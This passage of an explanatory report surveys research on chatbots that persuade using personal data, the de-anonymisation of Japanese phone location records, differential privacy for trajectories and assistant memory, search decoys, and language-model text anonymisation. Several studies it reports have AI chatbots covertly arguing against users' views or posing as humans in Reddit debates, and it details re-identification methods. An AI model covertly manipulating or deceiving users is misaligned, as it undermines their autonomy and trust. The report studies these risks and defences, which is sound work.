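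While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without. Over all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing on a seven-point scale, but the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

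The signals may not have caused the difference in persuasion. When the chatbot had them, it asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, and its conversations were shorter. A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive even without the signals. To rule this out, the researchers could have given the model the same instructions and another person's heart rate.

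An earlier check offers some evidence that the signals changed what the model wrote. Judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all the replies when the model had both the signals and the instruction to use them, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. The model may still have misjudged people's emotions, because a faster pulse can come from excitement, annoyance or a warm headset.

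### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

An assistant can influence people over time as well as in a single chat, perhaps by becoming the adviser they turn to. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, studied this in a five-day trial that 992 people completed. Every day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing a set topic about relationships, such as how to set boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots:

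- The control chatbot remembered nothing from previous days.
- The memory chatbot had a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey chatbot had a summary of a questionnaire about the person's background, personality, life events and hobbies, which took 26 minutes at the median.

Participants with a personalised chatbot, whether it used memory or survey data, felt that it knew them better. Yet for most outcomes, talking to any chatbot for five days mattered more than whether it was personalised. People in all three groups came to feel closer to their chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful, and personal data did not speed this up.

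To measure reliance, the researchers asked participants to list unusual uses for a household object and had the AI suggest some, including impossible ones. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

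After day one, both personalised groups reported following the chatbot's advice less than the control group did. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That cannot fully explain the memory group's result, because on the first day its chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, only instructions on how to personalise. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may have caused the difference. By day five, the gap between the survey group and the control group had roughly halved.

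The trial also examined how much people told the chatbot about themselves. Participants in all groups described their conversations as increasingly intimate, with no difference between groups. But when the researchers counted personal disclosures in the transcripts, these rose faster in the memory group. The average was 3.34 in that group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, a chatbot with memory gradually collects more information for its user model without people noticing that they are sharing more.

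After five days, people who used the control or memory chatbot felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The survey group remained as comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers speculate that a chatbot given questionnaire answers seems more like a machine, whereas one that remembers earlier conversations can more easily replace a person. Both personalised groups were also less likely than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, so memory did not simply make people more dependent.

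Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Kirk and colleagues, in which giving a chatbot access to earlier chats made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool, but did not make it more appealing or affect their emotional and social health.

The DeepMind trial had enough people to detect moderate differences (about 0.3 standard deviations) but could easily have missed small ones. Its chatbots also had no position to promote. The trial therefore shows how personal data affects people's relationship with an adviser, but not whether an adviser could use the data to persuade them.

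### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

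Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through an argument they did not ask for.

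The low average could mean that the covert arguments failed, or that the chatbot seldom had a chance to make them. If the policy came up with only one participant in ten, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on those people, nearly as large as that of the open conversation, would average out at 0.034 over the whole group. The overall average is the right number for predicting how a biased chatbot would affect an election, but it could understate the effect on someone who discusses the policy with their assistant every day.

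Simon similarly argues that persuading people is easier than getting them to listen. An assistant already has its user's attention, but mostly for the user's own tasks. It has more chances to influence commercial choices than political ones, since Hanna has to choose a train every time she goes to Vienna. Assistants such as Dots and Muse can also start a conversation, whereas the covert chatbot waited for its subject to start one.

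The experiment doesn't show whether personal data helped. The chatbot's behaviour depended on one fact about each person, their existing opinion, and no group had a covert chatbot that lacked this fact.

The effects of open persuasion also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the shift from talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. An assistant could repeat its arguments, but none of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated open persuasion accumulate.

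Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign now has access to the technology. This is a reason to doubt large effects on public opinion. It is weaker evidence against small nudges in private purchases, which nobody outside the companies involved could easily observe.

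### What nobody in these experiments tested

The personal data in these experiments consisted mostly of questionnaire answers, a few demographic facts or short summaries of recent chats. None of them gave an assistant months of someone's real emails, locations, searches and requests, then measured whether it persuaded that person better than the same assistant without that data. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues name email archives, browsing history and calendars as richer sources that might have different effects. They also told their models to use only what participants had stated, so their trial did not test the use of inferred traits, which other researchers have shown models can produce. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic tests of personalisation and for long studies in real settings.

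An experiment on Reddit came closer to using real traces. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers entered into live debates with users who did not know they were arguing with a machine. For some replies, another model first inferred traits such as age, gender and politics from the user's posting history. The researchers stopped the experiment after an ethical backlash, and their findings circulated only as an anonymous extended abstract. Even a complete study of this kind would not have tested an assistant that someone relies on, because the accounts were strangers writing a few public comments.

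A proper test would give three groups the same assistant, with the user's own record in the first group, no record in the second, and someone else's record in the third, much like the false personalisation in the donation appeals. The researchers would also have to measure decisions with real consequences and give the assistant a goal that the user might not share.

Recruiting volunteers for this would be difficult because they would have to hand over months of private data and agree to let an AI try to persuade them. Detecting a gain as small as 0.43 points would take tens of thousands of volunteers. The companies that run assistants are much better placed than outside researchers to run the comparison, because they already have the records and could switch off memory for a random group of users.

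A long record of Hanna's behaviour could make an AI more persuasive or less. Months of traces might show which reminders she acts on, what she can afford and when she gives in, which a list of demographic facts would not. But some of the record would be out of date or wrong, such as a question about tablets that she asked for her mother, and false personalisation made the donation appeals less effective. The political experiments found a small gain using small amounts of data, so their results can't be used to estimate how much a long record would add.

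## Differential privacy tested on 100,000 Japanese phone users

An assistant can tailor its advice only to what it knows about a person, so limiting that knowledge would also limit any manipulation that depends on it. Differential privacy sets such limits mathematically. Researchers have tested it on a large set of Japanese phone records, and the results suggest that detailed movements are hard to publish safely.

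The YJMob100K dataset comes from users of the Yahoo Japan app. Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2023) describe how they prepared it as a shared benchmark for predicting where people go in *Metropolitan Scale and Longitudinal Dataset of Anonymized Human Mobility Trajectories*. The main part contains about 111.5 million records from 100,000 people over 75 days. The publishers replaced each position with one of 40,000 squares, 500 metres on a side, and each time with a half-hour slot. They numbered the days instead of dating them and withheld the city's name. The rules of a linked competition also banned attempts to re-identify anyone.

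### Finding the city and the dates

The squares kept their positions relative to one another, so a map of the activity in them still showed the outline of a city. In *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, Pintér (2024) rotated and mirrored that map and recognised the two large bays near Nagoya. Merging the squares into 4 km blocks did not hide the city, although Pintér had to adjust the matching method. The paper recommends adding noise to people's trajectories instead of concealing where they live.

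*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2026) confirmed the match statistically. The researchers compared the activity map, in eight orientations, with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya fitted best, with a correlation close to 1 when they grouped the squares into 25 large blocks. They then shifted the grid in small steps until the fit stopped improving. Each record still places a person somewhere within a 500-metre square, so the metre-level accuracy they report can apply only to the position of the grid.

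The researchers inferred the dates from daily patterns of activity. On some days activity peaked sharply in the morning and evening, as people commuted, and on others it rose and fell gently. Five commuting days were usually followed by two gentler ones, which identified the weekends. The researchers also found five apparent days off outside the weekends, four Mondays and one Tuesday. They searched the Japanese calendar from 2015 to 2024 and found only one period with public holidays in all five positions, beginning on Sunday, 15 September 2019. The Tuesday was 22 October, a one-off holiday for the new emperor's enthronement ceremony.

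The fit is imperfect because the researchers' list of days also labels Wednesday, 13 November as a day off, and no holiday explains that. But other events support the dates. Activity collapsed on what would be 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan. Yabe and colleagues had attributed that day's low numbers to a data collection problem, which the storm could also have caused. Activity at Nagoya's exhibition centre peaked during six known events, with the highest peak during a motor show that drew 205,900 visitors.

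### How exposed the users were

One random point from a person's trace singled out 13% of users, and two points singled out about 97%. When the times were known less exactly, two points still singled out roughly 75–90%. Home and work alone singled out 68%. Adding one other regularly visited place raised this to 91%, and adding two raised it to 98%.

These percentages don't depend on knowing the city or the dates, but discovering them made it possible to compare the traces with outside information. Someone who knew that a colleague had visited the motor show on a Friday could now look for that visit in the data. Mishra and colleagues did not try to name anyone, for ethical reasons, and they reported the problem to the publishers and to Japan's privacy regulator.

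The 68% also overstates how rare these home and work pairs are in the whole city, for the reason El Emam gave about card payments. Pintér's comparison with the census suggests the dataset covers only about 1% of residents, so someone who shares both squares with 50 others would still have about a 60% chance of looking unique in the dataset (0.99^50). Far fewer people would also share two or three further places.

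Mishra and colleagues also marked squares containing hospitals, places of worship, political offices and similar venues. Among people who had been in such squares, more than half could be singled out by the three they visited most. Being in a square does not show that someone entered the sensitive venue, since a 500-metre square may also contain shops and hundreds of flats.

### What differential privacy guarantees

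Differential privacy limits how much the output of a calculation can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a calculation that includes some randomness. M satisfies differential privacy with privacy parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with Hanna's true data as with different data in its place. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit.

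A single count needs only a little noise. Suppose a phone company publishes how many phones were in one square at midnight. Adding or removing Hanna changes the count by at most one, so noise with an average size of one gives ε = 1. A planner would not notice the difference between 3,000 phones and 3,001, but a reader could no longer be sure whether Hanna was there.

Protecting a whole trajectory is much harder because the same person appears in many counts. The average user in YJMob100K has about 1,115 records. If the company published 1,000 counts that each included Hanna, and protected each with ε = 1, the simplest rule for combining them would give a total of ε = 1,000. To keep the total at 1, each count would need noise of around 1,000 people. More careful rules need less noise, but the amount still grows with the number of counts.

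### Noise added to one location

The guarantee needs adapting when someone sends a single location to a service. If a report from Graz had to look almost the same as one from Vienna, no service could find Hanna a nearby restaurant. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, proposed a version that depends on distance. For any two places x and x′, and any set Z of places that the phone might report,

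Pr[report in Z | x] ≤ e^(ε d(x, x′)) × Pr[report in Z | x′]

Here d is the distance between the two places, so ε has a unit, such as "per kilometre". With ε = 1 per km, if two places are half a kilometre apart, a user at one is at most 1.65 times as likely to send a given report as a user at the other. For places 10 km apart, the limit is about 22,000 times. The service may therefore learn which city Hanna is in, but it should learn little about which street.

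To achieve this, the phone picks a random direction and moves the location by a random distance r, which has the probability density

ε² r e^(−εr)

The phone reports a location that is on average 2/ε from the true one, or 2 km at ε = 1 per km. At that setting, about 26% of reports fall within 1 km of the true location, and 4% fall more than 5 km away.

This works for an occasional request, but it protects a home much less well. If Hanna's phone adds new noise every time she is there, the errors point in different directions and largely cancel out when someone averages them. The root-mean-square error of the average of n reports is

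√6 / (ε√n)

At ε = 1 per km, this falls from 2.45 km for one report to about 0.25 km for 100. The guarantee also weakens. Andrés and colleagues showed that n reports with independent noise guarantee only nε, so 100 reports protect Hanna's home at ε = 100 per km. They considered independent noise useful only for a small number of points and suggested adding noise to a whole set of locations at once.

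Hanna's phone could avoid the averaging problem by choosing one false home and reporting it every time, but that fixed location could help an observer recognise her when she came back.

### Choosing a false place from a list

Another defence treats places as items on a list, with no notion of distance. In generalised randomised response, the phone reports the true square with probability p and otherwise chooses one of the other squares at random. If there are k squares, then

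p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

This satisfies local differential privacy, which means that any given report is at most e^ε times as likely with one true square as with any other.

The method works well for short lists of possible answers. With two answers and ε = 1, the phone reports the true one 73% of the time. With the 40,000 squares of YJMob100K, it reports the true square about once in 15,000 reports. Reporting the true square half the time would require e^ε = 39,999, or ε of about 10.6. The true square would then be about 40,000 times as likely to be reported as any particular false one.

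Researchers who know p can correct for the false reports when they estimate how many people were in each square, but only if enough true reports remain. If 1,000 of the 100,000 users were in one square, that square would receive an average of 2.54 reports at ε = 1, compared with 2.50 for an empty square. Chance typically shifts either count by about 1.6, so researchers could not detect the crowd.

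### What happened to the Japanese data

Mishra and colleagues first applied geo-indistinguishability to every point, with a setting based on a radius of 1 km. The activity map still matched Nagoya best, which is consistent with the guarantee, since it deliberately lets a city remain recognisable. Its limited protection of homes matters more. The noise made the researchers' guesses of where people lived less accurate, but the error grew only modestly as they increased the radius, because people return home so often.

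The researchers found no setting of randomised response that gave both strong protection and useful data. At ε of 2 or less, they could recover far fewer people's home and work squares, but the corrected map of people's locations was badly distorted. At ε of 6 or more, the map was accurate, but so were most of their guesses about home and work.

Setting ε = 6 protects little, even though the phone reports the true square only about 1% of the time. By a rough calculation, someone with 300 night-time records at home would have about three true reports of their home square. The other 297 reports would be scattered over 40,000 squares, so a square that appeared three times would stand out. At ε = 2, the same person would have only about a 5% chance of any true report.

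The third defence randomly relabelled the squares for each user to break up the map. The correlation with the population map fell to about 40%, and homes and workplaces became much harder to find. The data also became nearly useless for studying a city. Yet Nagoya was still the best match, by more than ten percentage points. This is puzzling, because shuffling each person's squares over the whole grid should leave an almost even map. The shuffle may have been more limited than the description suggests.

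Mishra and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot protect detailed trajectories without severely damaging the data's usefulness. Their tests support this only for noise added separately to each point, because they did not test methods designed for whole trajectories. They also did not recalculate how many points are needed to single someone out after adding the noise, although an observer who knew two true points could no longer expect to find them exactly in a noisy trace.

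### Protecting whole trajectories

One such method, PrivTrace, learns general patterns of movement under differential privacy and then generates artificial trajectories from them. Mishra and colleagues excluded it because its running time grows with the cube of the number of squares. With 40,000 squares that means about 64 trillion steps, which is demanding but not obviously out of reach, and using 2 km blocks would reduce it to about 16 billion. A test on a coarser grid would have been worthwhile, even if the artificial trajectories were less detailed.

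Researchers are still developing this approach. *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to movements along roads, without requiring users to trust a central collector.

Other artificial datasets start from totals instead of individual traces. *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Dataset of Individual Daily Trajectories for City-Scale Mobility Analytics* (Ozaki, Susuta and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of imaginary residents for central Tokyo and Fukuoka. The phone company KDDI supplied hourly counts of trips between small areas, broken down by age group and sex, and withheld counts below a minimum. An algorithm then adjusted the imaginary residents' days until their combined trips resembled the counts and they stayed in each place for realistic lengths of time. The data suit city planners, but each trajectory lasts only one day, so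 it would not reveal a weekly habit such as Hanna's Thursday appointment.

Totals without added noise can still leak information about individuals. *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2024) describes an attack that reconstructs people's movements from aggregated counts. With the researchers' improvements, the attack was up to 54% accurate on one public dataset and 32% on another. The researchers also judged that its original inventors had exaggerated its success. Withholding small counts, as KDDI did, should make such reconstruction harder, but it does not provide the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

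### How much tailoring survives the noise

Differential privacy can also limit how much anyone gains by tailoring a message to a person. Suppose that half of all users respond better to reminders about money and half to reminders about time. Hanna's device knows which group she belongs to, but reports it using randomised response. The best an outsider can do with one report is to believe it, which gives the right answer with probability

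e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

If a matching message earns one unit more than a generic one, and a mismatched message earns one unit less, the share of the possible gain that remains is

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

| ε | Best guess is right | Share of the gain from tailoring that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

At ε = 1, the outsider is right 73% of the time and wrong 27%, which leaves 46% of the gain. No other analysis of the report can do better, because the guarantee limits how much any report can shift the odds.

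Tailoring at ε = 1 does worse on average than sending everyone the generic message if a mismatch loses more than 2.72 times what a match gains. False personalisation reduced donations in the charity experiments, so such losses are plausible, but nobody has measured them for an assistant with a long record.

Repeated reports undo the protection here too. If Hanna's device answered the same question nine times with new noise each time, the majority answer would be right 93% of the time, and 87% of the gain would remain. To prevent this, the device would have to keep its first answer and repeat it.

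Even a strong privacy guarantee would do little against persuasion that works on everybody. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation. If noise at ε = 1 left 46% of that gain, it would shrink to about 0.2 points, but the rest of the conversation's effect, which is much larger, would stay the same. This is only an illustration, because those models had several facts about each person rather than a single binary trait.

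The same limit applies to helpful personalisation, such as restaurant suggestions, and to unwanted sales pitches. If the report concerned whether Hanna can eat shellfish, an assistant that received only the noisy version would be wrong 27% of the time.

### Published results and the raw record

The central version of differential privacy described earlier adds noise only to published statistics, so it would not stop Hanna's assistant from reading her calendar and choosing when to act.

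The same applies to differential privacy in training. Models need this protection because they can memorise their data. *Secrets Everywhere* examined models trained on YJMob100K and two other datasets. The researchers ranked each trace against realistic alternatives by the probability the model assigned to it. With a simple neural network, 88.9% of the YJMob100K traces tested ranked in the top tenth. Training with differential privacy would limit how much such a model could reveal about any one trace, but it would not hide the traces from the company that trained the model. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about assistants, where a private release leaves the raw records visible to whoever holds them.

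Differential privacy is also designed to let a company learn about people in general. Andrés and colleagues recall a well-known example in which an observer knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the national average. Publishing the average reveals her height to the observer, whether or not her own data went into it. Similarly, a company could learn under differential privacy that tired people accept the first train they are offered, then use Hanna's raw calendar to work out when she is tired.

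### Guarantees for an assistant's memory

Some researchers have tried adding noise to an assistant's memories before they reach the company that runs the language model. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which users mark each fact in their profile as shared or withheld. The user's device passes on the shared facts and replaces each withheld one with a category from a public list, choosing at random but favouring categories close to the truth. In one example, a user shared their job as a cultural project manager but withheld their work history, which the job would have given away. The system reduced the job to "Managers" and replaced the work history with "Clerical support workers".

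The researchers tested this on 500 profiles based on real requests to assistants, with invented choices about which facts to share. The main version kept 89% of the facts marked for sharing and revealed at most 35% of the withheld ones. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of the facts marked for sharing when they revealed as few of the withheld ones.

The mathematical guarantee explains only part of this result. Li and colleagues tested total values of ε from 2 to 8,192 and acknowledge that large values give weak guarantees. At 8,192, the guarantee limits probability ratios only to e^8192, a number with more than 3,500 digits, so the protection comes from replacing exact facts with broad categories, not from the noise. If a total of ε = 2 is split evenly across four withheld facts, each gets 0.5. Under the study's formula, the category closest to the truth can then be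 at most 1.28 times as likely as the least similar one. With ten categories, the device would choose the closest one at most 12.5% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. The strongest guarantees therefore leave the assistant with almost no information about the withheld facts.

*DP-MIND* (2026) adds noise to long documents and conversations before a remote model reads them. It processes the text in pieces and carries a memory from one piece to the next. Its tests include texts of up to a million tokens, the short units of text that models process. But *MemPrivacy* (2026) argues that formal methods still work poorly with the way people use assistants. Users tell a company's model sensitive facts directly and expect it to remember them, so the company has already received the information the noise was meant to hide.

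Another approach lets the assistant know everything about its user but limits what other companies can learn from its answers. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) considers a meal-planning app that repeatedly asks someone's assistant for advice. No single answer mentions diabetes, but a long series of low-sugar suggestions could reveal that the person has it. The proposed system puts a trusted program between the assistant's memory and the model that writes the replies. The program reads the memory and randomly picks a general instruction from a fixed list, such as "give blood-sugar-conscious advice". Better-suited instructions are more likely to be picked. The model sees the instruction but not the memory.

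The program also keeps a running total of the privacy cost for each sensitive trait. Let B be the limit for one trait, and let M and M′ be two memories that differ only in the entries related to it. For every set O of possible conversations with the app,

Pr[conversation in O | M] ≤ e^B × Pr[conversation in O | M′]

When another choice would exceed the limit, the program gives the model a generic instruction instead. With B = 2, the whole conversation can shift the odds by a factor of at most 7.4, however many requests the outsider makes, compared with a factor of 36 from two choices in the earlier vegetarian example.

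Kim and colleagues tested the system with three language models on invented memories and others adapted from public texts. Classifiers used 16 answers to predict whether the memory contained the sensitive trait. With B = 2, they scored between 0.46 and 0.56, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. When the model received the relevant memories directly, they scored between 0.68 and 0.94. The protected assistant gave more of the personalised advice that users needed than a generic one, scoring 0.50–0.57 against 0.37–0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gave more personalised advice than the generic assistant to users whose memories did not call for it.

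These conversations were short, and a permanent assistant would soon use up its limit. In one version, a limit of B = 2 allowed only three personalised choices per trait before the system switched to the generic instructions. Another version spread the limit over a number of choices planned in advance. If Hanna's assistant answered 180 health-related requests from apps in a year, each choice would get an ε of about 0.011, which would make it almost random. The assistant could make one choice and repeat it without using up more of the limit, but if that choice was wrong, the apps would keep getting bad advice.

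The guarantee also requires someone to list every memory that could hint at a trait. If the list for Hanna's illness included her question about the tablet but missed the calendar entry "K., 3rd floor", that entry could still reveal her illness. Lin and colleagues describe a related problem with guarantees that cover one record at a time. Under the general rule, a fact that appears in k records is protected only at kε. Twenty Thursday appointments, each protected at ε = 1, would therefore leave the habit protected only at ε = 20.

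Lin and colleagues surveyed research up to November 2026 and found that the direct evidence on protecting an assistant's memory came from controlled tests rather than everyday use. In Kim and colleagues' system, the trusted program still reads the raw memory. If the company behind Hanna's assistant ran that program, the meal-planning app would receive less information about her, but the company would know as much as before.

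## Decoys, coarser data and rewritten text

People and companies can also hide a pattern by making data less precise, adding false records or rewriting text before they send it. Unlike differential privacy, these methods usually have no mathematical guarantee, so how well they work depends on how an attacker tries to undo them.

### Phone records in 25 km squares

In *There goes Wally* (2018), Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues studied one day of records from more than 30 million customers of a European phone company. The average phone produced 279 records that day, because the company logged events such as data requests and moves between masts as well as calls and texts. Four random points singled out 95% of people, with masts grouped into 200-metre squares and times into five-minute slots.

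Lengthening the slots to an hour cut this to 35%. The rule from the 2013 phone study would have predicted about 74%. The fall was steeper, probably because four points from a single day often share the same few places and hours. Someone who knew ten points could still single out 81% of people with hourly slots, or 64% with five-minute slots and 25 km squares. Combining hourly slots with 125 km squares reduced the figure for ten points to 1%, but such records show little more than a person's region.

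The researchers also compared whole traces, which they found "only slightly less distinct" with 25 km squares than before. Between 60% and 90% were still unique, depending on the length of the slots.

Much of that uniqueness probably came from when phones made records rather than where people went. In this strict comparison, a second trace matched the first only if it had a record in the same square for every slot in which the first had one. Suppose Hanna and a neighbour both stay home all day, in the same square. Hanna's phone makes records in 30 slots, and the neighbour's is active in a random half of all slots. The chance that the neighbour's phone covers all 30 is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion, so the traces would almost certainly not match.

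A looser comparison ignored any slot in which either phone did not connect to the network and required only one shared square in each of the others. With 15-minute slots and 125 km squares, 75% of traces were unique under the strict comparison and 1% under the loose one. With 25 km squares, 7% were unique under the loose comparison. The loose comparison may understate the risk, because a phone that hardly connected all day matches almost any other phone. But it is probably the better guide to what someone could do with a different kind of record, such as card payments, which would not show when a phone connected to the network.

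Pyrgelis and colleagues suggest combining coarser data with false records and suppression, which means deleting revealing records. They did not test the combination, but their other results suggest why it should help. Quiet places contributed most to unique matches, however long the time slots were. Longer slots hide someone at a busy station because more people pass through in an hour than in five minutes. A village mast may still have only one visitor in that hour, in which case deleting the record removes the identifying clue.

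False records make more traces resemble the real one. If 50 other traces contained an invented visit to the village, someone who knew that Hanna had been there would have 51 candidates instead of one. A second known point would narrow these down again unless some of the 50 traces also contained it. A false trace therefore has to match Hanna's at several points, and it has to be physically possible, since no phone can be in Graz at 9:00 and Vienna at 9:05. False records also make the data less accurate for planners, who would count 50 visits that never happened.

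### False searches and false clicks

TrackMeNot, a Firefox plugin, hides a person's real searches among false ones. Its design paper, *TrackMeNot* (2011), distinguishes two levels of protection. At the weaker level, a search engine can learn the user's general topics but can't tell which searches are real. The stronger level also hides the topics, which takes far more false searches.

By default, the plugin sent about ten false searches an hour, using a changing list of phrases first taken from news feeds and popular searches. It could also send a burst of false searches when the user searched, and click on some of the results. But consecutive false searches were usually unrelated, whereas people often search for several related things in a row.

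Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, used this difference to find the real searches of three users. They grouped searches by meaning and labelled the largest group as real. In their two smallest sets, of 79 and 131 searches, every search they labelled real was real, but they found only five and ten, or 15% and 25% of the real ones. In the largest set, of 600 searches, only 12.5% of their labels were right, because the false searches had begun to form groups of their own. The larger number of searches would not protect someone for long, since a search engine could divide a long history into single days and examine each one separately.

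A later test, described in *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025), gave a less clear result. It used four standard classifiers to separate 390 TrackMeNot searches from 1,002 real ones in the AOL data, with accuracy ranging from 72% to 84%. Labelling every search as real would have been 72% accurate, and two of the four classifiers did almost no better. The best classifier did, but the real searches dated from 2006. If the TrackMeNot searches were more recent, it may have partly been separating old topics from new ones.

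AdNauseam applies the same idea to advertising by clicking on adverts in the background. If it clicks on them all, a click no longer shows what interests Hanna. But hardly anyone clicks on every advert, so an advertising company could recognise the pattern and ignore those clicks. Her searches and the pages she visits would still reveal her interests.

*Your Interests According to Google* (2016) describes two ways to filter out decoys. A company can examine each search, or it can compare the user's whole profile with the profiles of ordinary people. For a single search, Bayes' rule gives

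odds that it is real = (real searches / false searches) × P(search | Hanna) / P(search | tool)

Suppose Hanna makes 20 searches a day and a tool adds 80 false ones. If each of her searches is 100 times as likely as each of the tool's to be for a Graz tram timetable, the odds that a timetable search is hers are 25 to 1, a probability of 96%. Increasing the false searches to 800 would only lower this to 71%. If the tool imitated her well enough that her searches were only twice as likely as its own to be for the timetable, 80 false searches would lower the probability to 33%.

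Decoys have to resemble a plausible life to get past the second filter. Random searches lack the weekly pattern of Hanna's habits. A convincing set of decoys might suggest a beekeeper in Linz who commutes on weekdays and buys hive parts in spring, and the tool would have to keep this up for months. The agent defence that downloads every page linked from a site has an easier task, because a real reader might open any of those pages.

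Convincing decoys can also cause trouble. A company that believed them might harmlessly show Hanna beekeeping adverts, but it might also conclude that she was ill or in debt. TrackMeNot let users restrict the topics of its false searches, partly to avoid topics that might be unacceptable in their circumstances.

### How well people spot what they reveal

Rewriting a message to hide a trait requires knowing which words reveal it, and most people are poor judges of this. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts that each let a language model infer one of eight traits. Participants recognised the trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did not do detectably better than others.

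The researchers then told participants which trait to hide and asked them to rewrite the text. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped the model from inferring the trait. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. In one text, a taxi driver mentioned "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still revealed the job. ChatGPT changed it to "interacting with them", which hid the job.

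ChatGPT did worse on a text about a ghost in a Munich palace. It removed the palace's name but kept the mentions of an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant who also removed those clues succeeded. In everyday use, people would first have to notice that a text revealed something, so their success rate would probably be lower than 28%.

### Language models as anonymisers

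In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) used the ability that creates the problem, inferring personal traits from text, to find the revealing words. One model guesses the writer's traits and explains its reasoning. A second model rewrites the text to remove the clues the first one used, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds.

With this method, GPT-4's accuracy in inferring traits from the comments of 426 Reddit users fell from 86.7% to 41.6%. Microsoft's Azure service, which masks items such as names, places and dates, reduced it only to 66.3%. GPT-4 protected people better after two rounds with the guesses than after five rounds without them.

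Specific facts were easier to hide than general ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 still inferred 46.1% of the countries in the test but only 1.3% of the cities. Some of the remaining accuracy probably came from guessing common answers, which rewriting can't prevent.

Fifty people also rated some of the anonymised texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping their meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's. The score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

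The attacker in this test used the same instructions as on ordinary text and did not try to reverse the defence's changes. Tests with other models as attackers showed that the GPT-4 results had overstated the protection from the fifth round by about four percentage points. The researchers warn that a more capable attacker, or one with background knowledge, might still succeed.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, tested rewriting against a newer model, GLM-5, on comments by invented users. They also trained a small model to rewrite text on the user's own device, so the original need not go to another company. At its most protective setting, this model hid more than Staab and colleagues' method did with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it preserved less of the meaning, scoring 0.42 compared with about 0.75.

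When the small rewriting model was rewarded in training only for making an attacker guess wrongly, it learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them. A stronger attacker then recovered some of the hidden traits, so a text that misleads one model may still contain the information.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether attackers that could search the web could name the real people that invented interviews were based on. It tested defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one attacker had already identified.

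| Study | What the attacker sought | Original text | After masking names and similar details | After other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | traits of Reddit users | 86.7% | 66.3% | 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting |
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | traits of invented users | 62.0% | 61.0% | 36.5% with Claude, 19.5% with the small model |
| Wen and Li | names of interviewees | 75.1% | 62.0% | 45.9% after paraphrasing, 34.2% with false details |

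The figures for the interviews are averages over 12 attackers. With masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85% of the interviews, so a person is much less safe against someone who can try several models. Planting false details worked best on average and changed less than 1% of the characters. But some attackers detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcription errors. False details, like false searches, have to fit a believable life. They could also lead an attacker to name an innocent person who happens to match them.

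### Obfuscated prompts

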